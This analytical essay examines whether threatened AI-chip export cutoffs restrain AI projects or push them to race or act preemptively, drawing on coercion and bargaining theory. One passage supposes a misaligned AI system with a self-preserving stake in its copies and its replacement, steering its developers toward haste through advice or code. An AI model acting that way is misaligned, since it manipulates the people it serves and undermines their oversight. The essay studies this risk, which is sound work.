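# Threatened supply cutoffs as triggers for racing or preemption by an AI project

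## What a threatened cutoff is and how an AI project can respond

A threatened supply cutoff is a denial of something an AI project needs that has been announced or is expected but has not yet taken effect. On 19 November 2026, for instance, a US Commerce Department rule took effect that gives data centres worldwide 90 days to obtain a licence if they already rent large amounts of advanced American computing power to Chinese companies. Operators without a licence by 17 February 2027 will "face future export restrictions", according to the rule as quoted in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

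Training and running an advanced AI model takes compute, meaning processing power and the specialised chips that provide it. Compute depends on memory, chipmaking machines, refined metals and electricity, and no single company or country produces all of these. Governments usually withhold them through export controls, which require sellers to get a licence before supplying listed goods, software or services to certain foreign buyers. Governments use these controls against rivals, but some researchers who fear that humans will lose control of AI want to use similar restrictions for safety. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty under which member states could bar outsiders from renting their AI chips. In both uses, the threat often becomes visible well before the supply is lost. The leading project (the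 company, state programme or combination of the two that is furthest ahead) then has some time to respond, either by slowing down or by speeding up.

### The supplies and who holds them

*Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), an economist's survey of the AI supply chain, compiles market shares for each layer as of July 2026. Most of the figures below describe the 2025 market.

| Supply | Main holder | Share of the market |
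|---|---|---|
| AI chips, design and sale | Nvidia (United States) | about 86% |
| Manufacture of the most advanced logic chips | Taiwan, chiefly the company TSMC | 92% |
| Advanced packaging, which joins logic and memory into a working AI chip | TSMC | about 90% |
| High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside the processor | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | all of it; the largest has about 57% |
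| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% |
| Rare earths, processing | China | 90% |
| Gallium, a metal used in some chips | China | 99% |
| Rented cloud compute | Amazon, Microsoft and Google (United States) | 63% together |
| Electricity | Local utilities, grid operators and permitting authorities | no dominant seller; a new US generator waits about five years for a grid connection |

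A government can withhold a supply it does not own. ASML sells the lithography machines, but governments decide which countries may have them. The November rule applies to American chips inside a foreign company's data centre in a third country, long after the original sale. Rented compute is especially vulnerable to such controls because the user never possesses the hardware. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that rented data centres overseas would have provided nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027.

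Most parties that control one supply also buy another, so a threat to cut one off invites a counter-threat. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) notes that American chip designers and cloud companies depend on Asian factories, memory and assembly, while those factories depend on foreign equipment and materials. On 24 November, a week after Washington published its new rule, China extended a pause on its own curbs on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told The Straits Times that Beijing "retains a re-escalation switch" in case the next American move on chips goes further.

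Gallium also shows why a cutoff is a different kind of danger from a price rise. Let θ be the share of a product's unit cost C that goes on one input, and p the input's price. Akimitsu uses the standard result that ∂ ln C / ∂ ln p = θ, so a small percentage rise in the price raises the product's cost by θ times that percentage. Suppose gallium made up a thousandth of a chip's cost. A 10 percent price rise would then add 0.01 percent to the chip's cost, and no chipmaker would change its plans over that. But a chipmaker that can't get gallium can't make the chip at any price, so it has more to fear from losing the input than from paying more for it.

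Market share alone is a poor guide to how much a threat will hurt, because the harm also depends on how long the buyer could manage without the holder and how quickly another supplier could step in. Akimitsu finds that China's hold on minerals comes mostly from refineries it chose to build and less from geology, so other countries could build refineries too, though it would take them years.

### The vocabulary of threats

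*Binding time* is the delay between the start of a cutoff and when it slows the project. It varies widely between supplies. A data centre that loses power stops at once unless it has generators, and a developer that rents chips loses them as soon as the operator closes its account. Chips that a project has already bought keep working after the seller stops shipping. A ban on lithography machines takes the longest to slow a project, since it affects only chips that future factories would have made.

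A project can fall behind even if a cutoff doesn't stop any of its current work. Akimitsu cites a finding that the compute used to train leading models has doubled roughly every six months. If rivals kept that pace, a project that started level with them but could add no compute would have half their training compute after six months and a quarter after a year.

Political scientists distinguish two kinds of threat. *Deterrence* is a threat meant to stop someone from starting an action, as when a state warns that it will sabotage any rival that begins training a superintelligent system. *Compellence* is a threat meant to make someone stop or reverse what they are already doing. The 90-day deadline is compellence for data centres that already serve Chinese customers and deterrence for operators that were only considering taking on such customers.

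The difference between compellence and deterrence affects how easy it is to give in. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, notes that a state that gives in to compellence does so publicly, whereas a deterred state simply does nothing, which outsiders can attribute to some other cause. An AI project that halts a training run after an ultimatum cannot claim that it never intended to start the run.

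Neither kind of threat works well without *assurance*, a promise that the threatened harm will not follow if the target complies. For example, a supplier might promise to keep selling chips to any project that admits inspectors. Assurances between Washington and Beijing have been short-lived. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. The rule would apply export restrictions to companies half-owned by blacklisted firms. Buyers plan data centres a year ahead, so a two-month extension gives them very little assurance that supplies will still be available when they need them.

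A *closing window* is a period in which an actor can still do something it expects to be unable to do later. For example, a developer faces one if it can rent chips in Malaysia until February but doubts that it can afterwards. The party making the threat sometimes faces one too. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that governments can restrain AI development today partly because so few factories make the chips, and that they could lose this ability as hardware spreads and better algorithms reduce the compute a dangerous model needs. If this is right, whoever controls a supply also has a reason to act soon.

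A closing window of opportunity can lead a state to attack, either preemptively or preventively. *Preemption* means acting first because the other side seems about to act. For example, a state might disable a rival's data centres because it believes the rival will attack its own within days. *Preventive action* means acting now because the balance of power is expected to worsen later. A state might sabotage chip factories this year because it fears what the rival's AI could do in five years. Karl Mueller, writing in the collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, regards preventive attack as the most likely route from an AI race to war. The possible targets he lists include laboratories, chip foundries, data centres, power stations and the researchers themselves, and the possible means include missiles, cyberattack,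 assassination and quiet sabotage.

The temptation can arise on either side of the race. Burdette and Demelash ask in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of advanced AI for themselves as well as to deny them to others. Mueller adds that leaders' beliefs about the technology and its timing matter more than the truth, and this applies to every term above. A cutoff that nobody has planned can still provoke a reaction if the target expects it.

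### Five responses

If a developer trains its models on rented chips and learns in November that its access may end in February, it has five broad options.

The project can comply by giving up the conduct the threat was aimed at, or by accepting conditions such as a cap on the size of its training runs. Compliance is possible only if the threat comes with a demand that the target can meet, and many export controls have none. The November rule requires data centre operators to get a licence or drop customers. It requires nothing of the Chinese developers who rent the chips, except that they keep their rentals under the licensing threshold. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the rule's text, which gives the purpose as undermining the ability of such companies to train advanced models on American chips. A target that is denied supply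 and offered no bargain has only the other four responses left.

An AI project can stockpile by buying chips or booking compute before the cutoff date. Barnett expects that governments might do the same on a larger scale. He reasons that if a state foresees a worldwide ban on advanced AI development, it could hoard compute beforehand to keep an unmonitored capability once the ban arrives.

Substitution, in which the developer looks for another source or a way to need less, takes longer. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists three forms of substitution that chip controls encourage: smuggling, algorithms that get more from less compute, and a domestic supply chain.

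An AI project threatened with a supply cutoff can accelerate, bringing its largest training run forward to finish before access ends. This need not be reckless, since a company may free the chips by cancelling less urgent projects. Acceleration becomes racing when the project saves time by cutting back on testing, security or review.

Finally, the developer's side can move against whoever controls the supply before the cutoff takes effect. This is mostly an option for states, though Mueller mentions the possibility that AI companies could attack their commercial rivals. A government might impose its own embargo, or go as far as the sabotage and strikes on Mueller's list.

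Of the five responses, only compliance counts as restraint, because only compliance changes the conduct that the threat was about. The other four leave that conduct in place and act on some part of the threat. Stockpiling lengthens the binding time. Substitution reduces the loss, often permanently, because a new factory or a more efficient training method outlasts the dispute that prompted it. Acceleration is an attempt to reach the project's goal before the penalty takes effect, and acting first targets the other side's ability or will to carry out the threat.

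An AI project can weaken the threat of a cutoff without necessarily defeating it. Stockpiles age and run down, smuggled chips arrive in small and unreliable lots, and a hurried training run may fail. Whoever controls the supplies might reasonably accept a rival that continues more slowly and at greater cost, but that outcome is much less satisfactory if the threat was meant to stop a dangerous project altogether.

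Projects can also combine these responses, such as by complying in public while stockpiling chips. This makes the evidence hard to interpret. AI developers buy chips and look for efficient algorithms even when nobody threatens their supply, so a jump in orders after an announcement proves little without an estimate of what orders would have been otherwise.

### The company, its government and the AI system

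"The project" is a convenient name for at least three actors, and a threat can push them in different directions.

The company cares about customers, contracts, legal exposure and its position against competitors. Its government cares about national power and about what giving way would signal in the next dispute, since a great power that gives way may expect further demands. The two diverged within days of the November rule. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reported that Malaysia's trade minister had told operators there to follow the American restrictions. A data centre in Malaysia can drop a customer and carry on. But China's companies stood to lose the compute, and Stanciuc's *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry had promised to retaliate if the United States enforced the restrictions.

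Governments are not single-minded either. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rule, but its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the writing to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

How far the company and the state diverge depends on who runs the project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes one future in which private companies lead with little government interference and another in which the US government runs a national project to establish control over AI worldwide. If a private company leads, its chief executive could accept terms that the president would refuse. A national project largely removes that difference, and with it a possible check on racing or preemption.

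The third actor is the AI system itself. Barnett and Scher list loss of control, in which AI pursues its own goals at humanity's expense, separately from war and from misuse by people. A misaligned system, one with goals that its developers did not intend and would reject, could have its own stake in the timing of a cutoff, because fewer chips might mean fewer running copies of it or its replacement by a smaller model. A company that would rather comply and a government that would rather negotiate could then be taking advice, or receiving code, from a system that benefits if they hurry. A system without such goals has no stake in the timing, so the only actors to consider are the company and the government.

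### Restraint or haste

Does a visible threat to withhold supplies hold an AI project back, or does it push the project, its government or a misaligned system inside it to act before the cutoff takes effect?

On one view, a threatened cutoff restrains an AI project. The project needs the next generation of chips and cannot make them, so it will accept limits rather than lose them. The best-known argument of this form concerns sabotage instead of supplies. Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed regime in which states threaten to cripple any rival's bid for AI dominance. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reduces the argument to three claims: China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence; China will therefore act to disrupt the project; and the United States will back down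 rather than risk a world war. The argument for a supply threat needs similar claims, except that the project backs down to avoid losing chips rather than to avoid a war.

The other answer is that the threat gives the project a deadline and a motive. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Brookings commentary's claim that American chip controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress, because engineers short of compute learn to use it better. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects threats of preventive war as a way to control AI and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead.

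The two answers predict different behavior in the weeks between announcement and cutoff. If a threat restrains a project, the project should shelve or shrink the work in question, and its chip orders should stay near the previous trend. If the threat speeds the project up, chip orders should jump, training runs should start earlier than planned, and the time for safety testing should shrink as the cutoff approaches.

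## When the threat of a cutoff restrains its target

By June 1945, French troops under Charles de Gaulle had occupied the Aosta Valley in northern Italy against the wishes of the other Allies and announced that they would treat any attempt to dislodge them as a hostile act. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would receive no more American supplies until it withdrew. The French could not manage without those supplies, so they withdrew.

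Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, uses the episode to explain why withholding supplies can work where force would be too dangerous. The target of an invasion has to respond the day it happens. A supply cutoff does little harm at first, so the target is never forced to fight at any particular moment and decides for itself how long to endure the shortage.

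An AI project that depends on foreign chips as heavily as the French army depended on American supplies might give way for the same reasons. Threatening to cut off its chips is also less likely to start a war than the sabotage that MAIM envisages. But a threat gives the target time to stockpile, and trade sometimes rises while sanctions are only a threat.

### What a threat needs in order to work

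For a threat to restrain its target, the target must believe it and expect to lose more from the punishment than it would gain by carrying on. Schelling adds in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that the target must also know what the other side wants and expect to escape the harm if it complies.

Some simple algebra shows how the conditions fit together. Suppose that the conduct in dispute is worth *v* to an AI project and that a cutoff would cost it *c*. Let *p* be the probability of a cutoff if the project defies the threat, and *q* the probability of a cutoff even if it complies. Defiance is then worth *v* − *pc* on average, and compliance is worth −*qc*. The project does better by complying when

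(*p* − *q*)*c* > *v*.

Suppose a project values a training run at 30 and would lose 100 from a cutoff. If it expects a cutoff with probability 0.8 when it defies the supplier and 0.1 when it complies by giving up the run, complying reduces its expected loss by 70, so it should comply. If the probability after complying is instead 0.6, the threat is just as believable and severe, but complying reduces the expected loss by only 20, so the project should continue the run. An unclear demand has much the same effect, because a project that doesn't know what would satisfy the supplier can't do much to lower its risk.

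Truman's threat did well on every count. The French army stood to lose a great deal over what de Gaulle's government called a minor frontier adjustment. Truman demanded only a single withdrawal, and France, as an ally, had good reason to expect its supplies to resume.

Advanced AI is a much bigger prize than an Alpine valley. Borghard (2021) argues in *Strategies of Coercion are Effective* that American coercion often fails because Washington overlooks how much more the target cares about the issue. A government that expects AI to decide its future security will set *v* very high, and even a severe cutoff might not outweigh it. A company that wants to release a slightly better product has much less at stake.

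### Stopping a project and keeping one from starting

Compellence is harder than deterrence partly because the state making the threat usually has to move first. Schelling explains that a state can deter by setting a tripwire and waiting. It can even threaten a punishment far out of proportion to the offence, because the punishment never happens if the threat works. To compel, it usually has to start the punishment and keep it going until the target acts, so it must be able to withstand the harm to itself for that long. A government that cuts off chips has to accept its own companies' lost sales for months or years.

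Assurance is also harder in compellence than in deterrence. A state that deters only has to keep leaving the target alone, while a state that compels has to promise not to make a second demand once the target has met the first. Schelling thought that only a long record of keeping such promises could make this convincing.

A threat to cut off chip sales deters if the sales will end once a project starts training a model above a certain size, and compels if they will end unless the project halts a run already under way. The American rule of November 2026 sets no such condition for Chinese developers, so for them it is mostly denial. Having fewer chips may still slow a project, but Schelling's theory gives no reason to expect denial to change the project's aims.

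A threatened cutoff is therefore most likely to restrain a project when it would take effect only if the project passed a limit it has not yet reached. Even then, the limit has to be sharp. Schelling describes a child who, told not to go in the water, sits on the bank with his feet in it, then stands up, then wades. A developer facing a compute limit could similarly split its work into runs that each stay just under the threshold.

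### How often threats of sanctions work

Economic sanctions provide the largest body of evidence on such threats, and scholars long found it discouraging. In the standard dataset, 34 percent of sanctions between 1900 and 1990 succeeded, and one critic who re-examined the cases lowered the figure to 5 percent. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, argues that these figures leave out most of the successes. Sanctions hurt both sides, so a target that would rather concede than suffer them should concede as soon as it believes the threat. The sanctions that governments impose therefore fall mainly on targets that have decided to hold out. Only five of the 116 cases in the standard dataset ended at the threat stage, before sanctions were imposed.

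Drezner looked for the missing cases in 195 disputes in which the United States used or threatened sanctions over trade barriers, labour standards or environmental rules. American officials follow a formal procedure in such disputes, so even a threat they never carry out leaves a record. He counted a case as a success if the target made significant concessions and put them into practice.

| Subject of dispute | Successes when the US only threatened | Successes when the US imposed sanctions |
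|---|---|---|
| Trade barriers | 40 of 71 (56%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| Labour standards | 15 of 26 (58%) | 0 of 7 (0%) |
| Environmental rules | 35 of 38 (92%) | 20 of 38 (53%) |
| All | 90 of 135 (67%) | 25 of 60 (42%) |

The gap for trade barriers narrowly missed statistical significance, but the overall gap was very unlikely to be chance.

A larger dataset points the same way. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi 2014) describes TIES, which covers 1,412 cases from around the world. Governments only threatened sanctions in 567 of them and imposed sanctions in 845. If negotiated settlements count as successes and unknown outcomes as failures, sanctions succeeded in 262 of the threat-only cases (46 percent) and 314 of the imposed cases (37 percent). On a stricter definition, which requires the target to give in at least partly, sanctions of both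 kinds succeeded in 37.5 percent of the cases with a known outcome.

These comparisons overstate how often threats work. When a target defies a threat and the sender follows through, the case counts as an imposed sanction, so many failed threats are left out of the threat-only group. A fairer measure is the share of all threats that worked without being carried out. If every dispute in Drezner's sample began with a threat, as the formal procedure suggests, that share is 90 of 195, or 46 percent, rather than 67 percent. In TIES, some of the 845 imposed sanctions followed a failed threat and others came without warning. The share there is between 19 percent (262 of 1,412), if all of those sanctions followed a threat, and 46 percent, if none did.

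Two other selection effects bias the record in opposite directions. Governments may avoid making threats they expect to fail, as Drezner acknowledges, which makes recorded threats look more effective than threats in general would be. But some targets behave well because they foresee sanctions, without ever being threatened. Morgan and colleagues exclude standing threats, such as American laws that would punish any country for sponsoring terrorism, because most countries were never going to do it and counting them all as successes would be absurd. The exclusion is sensible, but an AI project that quietly stayed below a compute limit for fear of losing its chips would therefore not appear in any record of successful threats.

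The figures also come mostly from disputes with lower stakes than an AI race. Nearly half of the TIES cases concern trade alone, and Drezner's sample contains no security disputes. He does mention some successes over security, including Russian economic threats that led neighbouring states to make concessions as serious as transferring nuclear weapons. But he also expects economic coercion to win fewer concessions from adversaries than from allies. Drezner (1998), *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion*, argues that both sides weigh future conflicts as well as the immediate cost of sanctions. A target that expects to face the same opponent again worries that a concession now will weaken it next time. If the demand is also hard to divide, the result is a long deadlock. China and the United States expect further disputes, so a Chinese project is less likely to yield to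 an American threat than the average target in these datasets.

Some features of a chip cutoff should make the threat of one more effective. *Using the Carrot as the Stick*, a study of American foreign aid, cites an analysis of TIES that found threats of severe costs far more effective than threats of milder ones, and losing advanced chips would be a severe cost. Among TIES cases with known outcomes, sanctions succeeded 51 percent of the time when several countries acted together and 31 percent when one acted alone. A joint threat is at least possible because the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea each hold part of the chip supply. Morgan told The New York Times (2022) that enforcing sanctions can make later threats more believable even when the sanctions fail.

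### The assurance dilemma

A government that keeps enforcing sanctions also gives its targets reason to think that punishment will come whatever they do. In *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, Pauly (2024) uses the term "assurance dilemma" for this trade-off, in which steps that make a threat more believable can make the promise to withhold punishment less believable. Pauly regards it as a kind of commitment problem, in which a bargain that both sides prefer fails because one of them will later gain from breaking it.

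A threat can fail when its target doesn't trust the promise that comes with it, as a 2017 ransomware attack showed. Hackers linked to North Korea locked the files on 230,000 computers and demanded $300 to $600 for each. A week later only about 300 victims had paid, according to Pauly's *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* (2025), the conclusion to his book *The Art of Coercion*. The victims couldn't doubt the threat, since the hackers had already carried it out, but they correctly doubted that paying would get their files back.

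In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) tested the dilemma experimentally. In March 2018 they asked a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans to act as policy advisers in an imaginary crisis set in 2025. Beijing demands that the United States recognise China's claim to the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China calls the Diaoyu. If Washington refuses, China will harass American forces in the East China Sea.

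The researchers randomly varied whether respondents read that China or the United States had military superiority in the region, and whether they read that China had kept to a 2020 agreement dividing another group of islands with Vietnam or had since pressed Vietnam for more. Everyone then gave what were in effect estimates of *p* and *q*, rating on five-point scales how likely China was to contest the American presence if the United States refused and how likely even if it gave in.

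Chinese military superiority raised the credibility of the threat by about 0.40 points and lowered that of the assurance by about 0.18. A record of restraint towards Vietnam raised the credibility of the assurance by 0.34 points and had no detectable effect on that of the threat. Respondents also chose how firmly the United States should resist, from accepting the demand to rejecting it at all costs. Both treatments made them less willing to resist. The record of restraint reduced their willingness by about 13 percent and was at least as useful to China as military superiority.

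Power therefore helped China on balance, because it strengthened the threat more than it weakened the assurance. Cebul and colleagues warn that this won't always be true. Their typical respondent thought China only as likely as not to carry out its threat, so power could still make the threat much more convincing. When a target already believes the threat, more power may do little except weaken the assurance. Chinese developers probably do believe Washington's threats, since it has already restricted their chips.

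The experiment is a limited guide to AI projects. The respondents were ordinary citizens, the crisis was invented, and the two treatments explained only a small part of the variation in answers. The respondents were also advising a superpower, which can bear the consequences of resisting much better than most targets can. Cebul and colleagues expect officials to react in the same direction as the public, though perhaps more or less strongly.

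### Why strong countries fail to get their way

Pauly's *When Do Threats Work?* (2025), the introduction to the same book, reports that American threats have succeeded between 18 and 31 percent of the time, depending on the estimate. Stronger states in general have achieved their compellent aims in only 36 percent of cases. These low rates are surprising if all that matters is whether the target believes the threat, because a strong state can plainly do what it threatens.

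*Goliath's Curse* (Sechser, 2010) explains these failures with a model in which the target worries about its reputation. If a state gives in once, others may take it for an easy victim, so it may refuse even a minor demand. The coercer could compensate the target with a side payment or by asking for less, but Sechser argues that the coercer's military strength makes it harder to tell how much compensation the target needs. On this account, a government could reject a modest cap on AI training because it expects a tighter one to follow if it accepts.

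Cebul and colleagues accept much of this pattern but offer a simpler motive. They suggest that the target refuses because it expects further demands whatever it does, so it may as well keep what it has. If Sechser is right, a supplier can win compliance by offering compensation or scaling back its demand, but on Cebul and colleagues' account it first needs a record of leaving compliant targets alone.

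A more damaging objection to Sechser is that strong states make open threats mainly to opponents who have already decided to take the risk, because a weak state that knows it would lose will usually avoid provoking a strong one. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* similarly argues that reputation has a clearer effect on whether crises start than on who wins them. The Senkaku experiment avoided this selection problem by assigning power at random, and the more powerful China met less resistance. Some of the apparent curse may therefore come from the sample of threats rather than from power itself.

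Resisting for the sake of reputation may not serve the target well, either. Treisman (2004) argues that selective appeasement apparently slowed the break-up of the British Empire, while Habsburg Spain hastened its decline by defending its reputation whatever the consequences. A government persuaded by this argument might accept a limit on its AI project and save its strength for a more important dispute.

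But governments do not always calculate this calmly. In survey experiments, Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang found strong evidence of provocation, in which a threat makes its target more determined to resist, and weaker evidence that honour, vengeance and concern for reputation explain it. Provocation raises *v* in the algebra above because the target now values defiance itself. A public ultimatum to a national AI project seems more likely to provoke its target than a private warning to a company.

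### Lessons from nuclear bargaining

A threat to an advanced AI project is more like pressure on a nuclear programme than like a trade dispute. The target may see either kind of project as vital to its security, and it has reason to hide what it is doing. Pauly studied nuclear programmes in South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran, using archives, interviews and, for Iraq, recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings with his advisers. He concludes that the targets seldom doubted the threats, and that their main doubt was usually whether concessions would bring relief.

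In the 1970s and 1980s, South Africa faced pressure to end apartheid and to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would have required it to give up nuclear weapons. Its leaders concluded that sanctions over apartheid would continue even if they gave up the bomb. They refused to sign and built a secret arsenal. For such cases, Pauly recommends attaching a separate punishment to each demand. A government that withheld chips over both AI safety and an unrelated trade dispute would give a project little reason to improve its safety.

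In Iraq, making a concession risked revealing information that could lead to new demands. After the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam destroyed his weapons programme and admitted inspectors, but he disclosed only what he believed his opponents already knew. When he decided that cooperation would not end the sanctions, he told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". An AI project that admits inspectors in exchange for chips takes the same risk, because the inspectors may discover capabilities that prompt a new demand.

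Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, and many observers credit the American invasion of Iraq that year. Pauly finds that the invasion also deepened Muammar Qaddafi's fear that he would disarm and be attacked anyway. American and British negotiators spent months reassuring him. They kept officials who wanted to go further out of the talks, and they privately showed Libya how much of its programme they had already uncovered, so that it would have less to lose by confessing. In 2011, American and British air power helped to overthrow Qaddafi.

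Despite that example, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015. The United States had separated its nuclear sanctions from those over missiles and foreign policy, and had passed a law limiting Congress's ability to interfere with lifting them. Israel, which could have punished Iran on its own, had decided against air strikes for the time being. In 2018 the United States left the agreement and restored the sanctions. Both deals suggest that a supplier with a poor record can still obtain compliance if it works hard enough to make its assurances credible, although breaking them presumably makes later assurances harder to believe.

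One of Pauly's own examples partly contradicts him. In 2003 Iran scaled back its work on nuclear weapons without any assurance, because it feared an American attack. The algebra is consistent with this, since a large enough *c* can make even a small reduction in risk worthwhile. But Iran complied only partly. It moved some of the work underground and into activities that were easier to deny, then began asking for assurances. An AI project might respond to a severe but unconditional threat in the same way, by stopping its most visible training runs and continuing elsewhere.

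Pauly studied only four countries and chose them to examine assurance, so his cases cannot establish how much assurance matters compared with fear. But they make it hard to argue that a severe threat is enough by itself. Policymakers still seem to lean towards that view. Pauly found that US National Security Strategy documents published since 1987 contain, on average, thirteen times as many threats as assurances.

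A supplier can reward compliance with a threatened cutoff by continuing to sell, whereas a government that has already imposed sanctions has to lift them, often against domestic opposition. Between 2009 and 2019, the US Treasury office that administers sanctions added twice as many people, companies, ships and aircraft to its lists as it removed. A project that can still buy chips therefore has better reason to expect a reward for complying than one that has already lost access, which favours bargaining before the deadline.

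The promise must also last, and rapid progress in AI makes that harder to believe. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider whether the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use advanced AI to threaten their survival. They identify two obstacles. One is power shift, in which AI makes the United States so much stronger that the promise may no longer suit it. The other is type shift, in which the officials who made the promise may leave office or change their minds. Both obstacles apply to a promise to keep selling chips. A Chinese project that accepted a limit in return for continued supply would weaken its position relative to a country that might soon have less reason to keep the agreement. Patell and Guest think reassurance is more feasible when rivals are unsure that AI will confer overwhelming power, because a modest increase in their confidence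 in US restraint might then be enough to keep them from attacking.

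## When a closing window makes acting now better than waiting

A supplier's promise to keep selling chips is hardest to believe when the supplier expects to be stronger by the time it must deliver. A project that doubts the promise can wait and hope the supplier keeps it, or use its chips as fully as it can while it still has them. Theorists of war have long studied a similar choice facing states that expect to grow weaker, which also have a reason to act early.

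### Windows, real and imagined

Van Evera's *Causes of War* lists fluctuations in the relative power of states among five conditions that make war more likely. He calls the period before a decline a window. In a window of opportunity, a chance to gain something is fading, and in a window of vulnerability, a danger is growing. A developer that expects to lose its rented chips in February faces both, because it will soon be unable to carry out its largest training run and competitors that keep their chips will pull ahead.

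In his 2018 lecture notes *Military Power and the Causes of War*, Van Evera describes several ways a closing window makes a declining state more aggressive. War now looks better to the state than war later. It also takes more risks in bargaining, since a war today would be less disastrous than one it had to fight from weakness. It puts little faith in the rising state's promises because it will soon be unable to enforce them.

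A closing window also shortens the time for diplomacy. In 1939 the Soviet Union wanted bases in Finland before Germany could turn east. It broke off negotiations and attacked before the Finns realised that refusing meant war. With more time, they might well have conceded enough to avoid it. A chip dispute with a 90-day deadline leaves little time to negotiate something as complicated as inspections, and even less if the project spends those days racing.

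The rising side, by contrast, has an incentive to put off any confrontation until it is stronger. But the danger remains, because one side can start a war alone.

Dependence on a foreign supplier does not always create a closing window. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) cites Copeland's finding that trade reinforces peace only when states do not fear that their partners will cut them off. If the same holds for AI, a project could depend on foreign chips for years without any urge to hurry, then change its plans within days of hearing about a new rule that threatens its supply.

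Van Evera thinks that windows are often perceived but rarely real, and he quotes Bismarck's remark that states that start preventive wars usually "commit suicide from fear of death". An AI project could make the same mistake by rushing a training run to beat a cutoff that no government intended to impose.

### Why full information does not solve the problem

War destroys things that both sides value, so there should always be some settlement both would prefer to fighting. Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* examines why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach one. One reason is that each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and has reason to bluff about them. The other is a commitment problem. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than face each other in a gunfight. Each would most like to shoot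 the other in the back, and there is no sheriff to stop them, so neither can trust the other's promise of peace.

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) works out how large a shift in power must be before bargaining fails. Suppose two states are dividing a stream of benefits worth *B* in total, and state 1 is growing stronger relative to state 2. Let *M*₁(*t*) and *M*₂(*t*) be what each could expect to secure by force at time *t*. Fighting destroys some of the benefits, so these two amounts sum to less than *B*.

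To keep state 2 from attacking today, state 1 has to offer it at least *M*₂(*t*). State 1 can hand over all of today's benefits and promise a share of tomorrow's. But by tomorrow it will be able to take *M*₁(*t*+1) by force, so nobody will believe a promise that leaves it with less than that. If δ is the weight that the states give to the next period relative to this one, no believable offer is large enough when

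δ*M*₁(*t*+1) − *M*₁(*t*) > *B* − [*M*₁(*t*) + *M*₂(*t*)].

The left side is how much stronger state 1 becomes in one period. The right side is the bargaining surplus, which is the total the two states would lose by fighting. Bargaining fails when the shift in power in one period is larger than this surplus.

Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of whatever the states are fighting over and each now has an even chance of winning. If state 2 fights today, it can expect half of the remaining 80 percent, or 40 percent of the original value. If it waits and state 1's chance of winning rises to 80 percent, state 1 can demand 64 percent in exchange for peace. That leaves state 2 with 36 percent, so it does better to fight now. If state 1's chance rises only to 70 percent, it can demand 56 percent, which leaves 44 percent, and state 2 does better to wait. The two choices are equally good when the chance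 rises by 25 percentage points. For states that care about the future almost as much as the present, Powell's condition reduces to Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*, where Δ is the rise in state 1's chance of winning and *d* is the share of the value that war destroys.

Both states in this example know the odds, the cost of war and what the other wants, yet state 2 still attacks. Fearon explains that it attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it does not fear being attacked. Inspections and open books could show an AI project exactly what its supplier intends today, but could not stop the supplier from demanding more once the project had fallen behind.

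More information can even make conflict more likely. Powell points out that Britain made concessions to Hitler in the 1930s while it was unsure what he wanted, and became more willing to fight as it found out. A government that learned how close a rival's AI project was to success might likewise cut off that project's chips sooner.

Powell argues that an indivisible prize doesn't explain war, and his argument would apply to advanced AI even if the winner took everything. Fighting over such a prize amounts to a lottery in which the players destroy part of the winnings. Both sides would do better to draw lots with the same odds and skip the fighting. They can't rely on the draw, though, because the loser could still go to war.

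A project that gives up chips today will also be in a weaker position when the supplier makes its next demand, because compute is a source of strength as well as the subject of the dispute. Powell discusses a model by Fearon in which a state can make a long series of such concessions without war, provided that each one shifts power only slightly. In Powell's version, fighting requires a single jump in the odds of winning of at least *d*/(1 − *d*), where *d* is the share of the value that war would destroy. If that share is a fifth, the jump must be at least 25 percentage points. A supplier that asked for a gradual reduction in compute would therefore run less risk of provoking a fight than one that demanded the whole data centre on which the project's lead depended.

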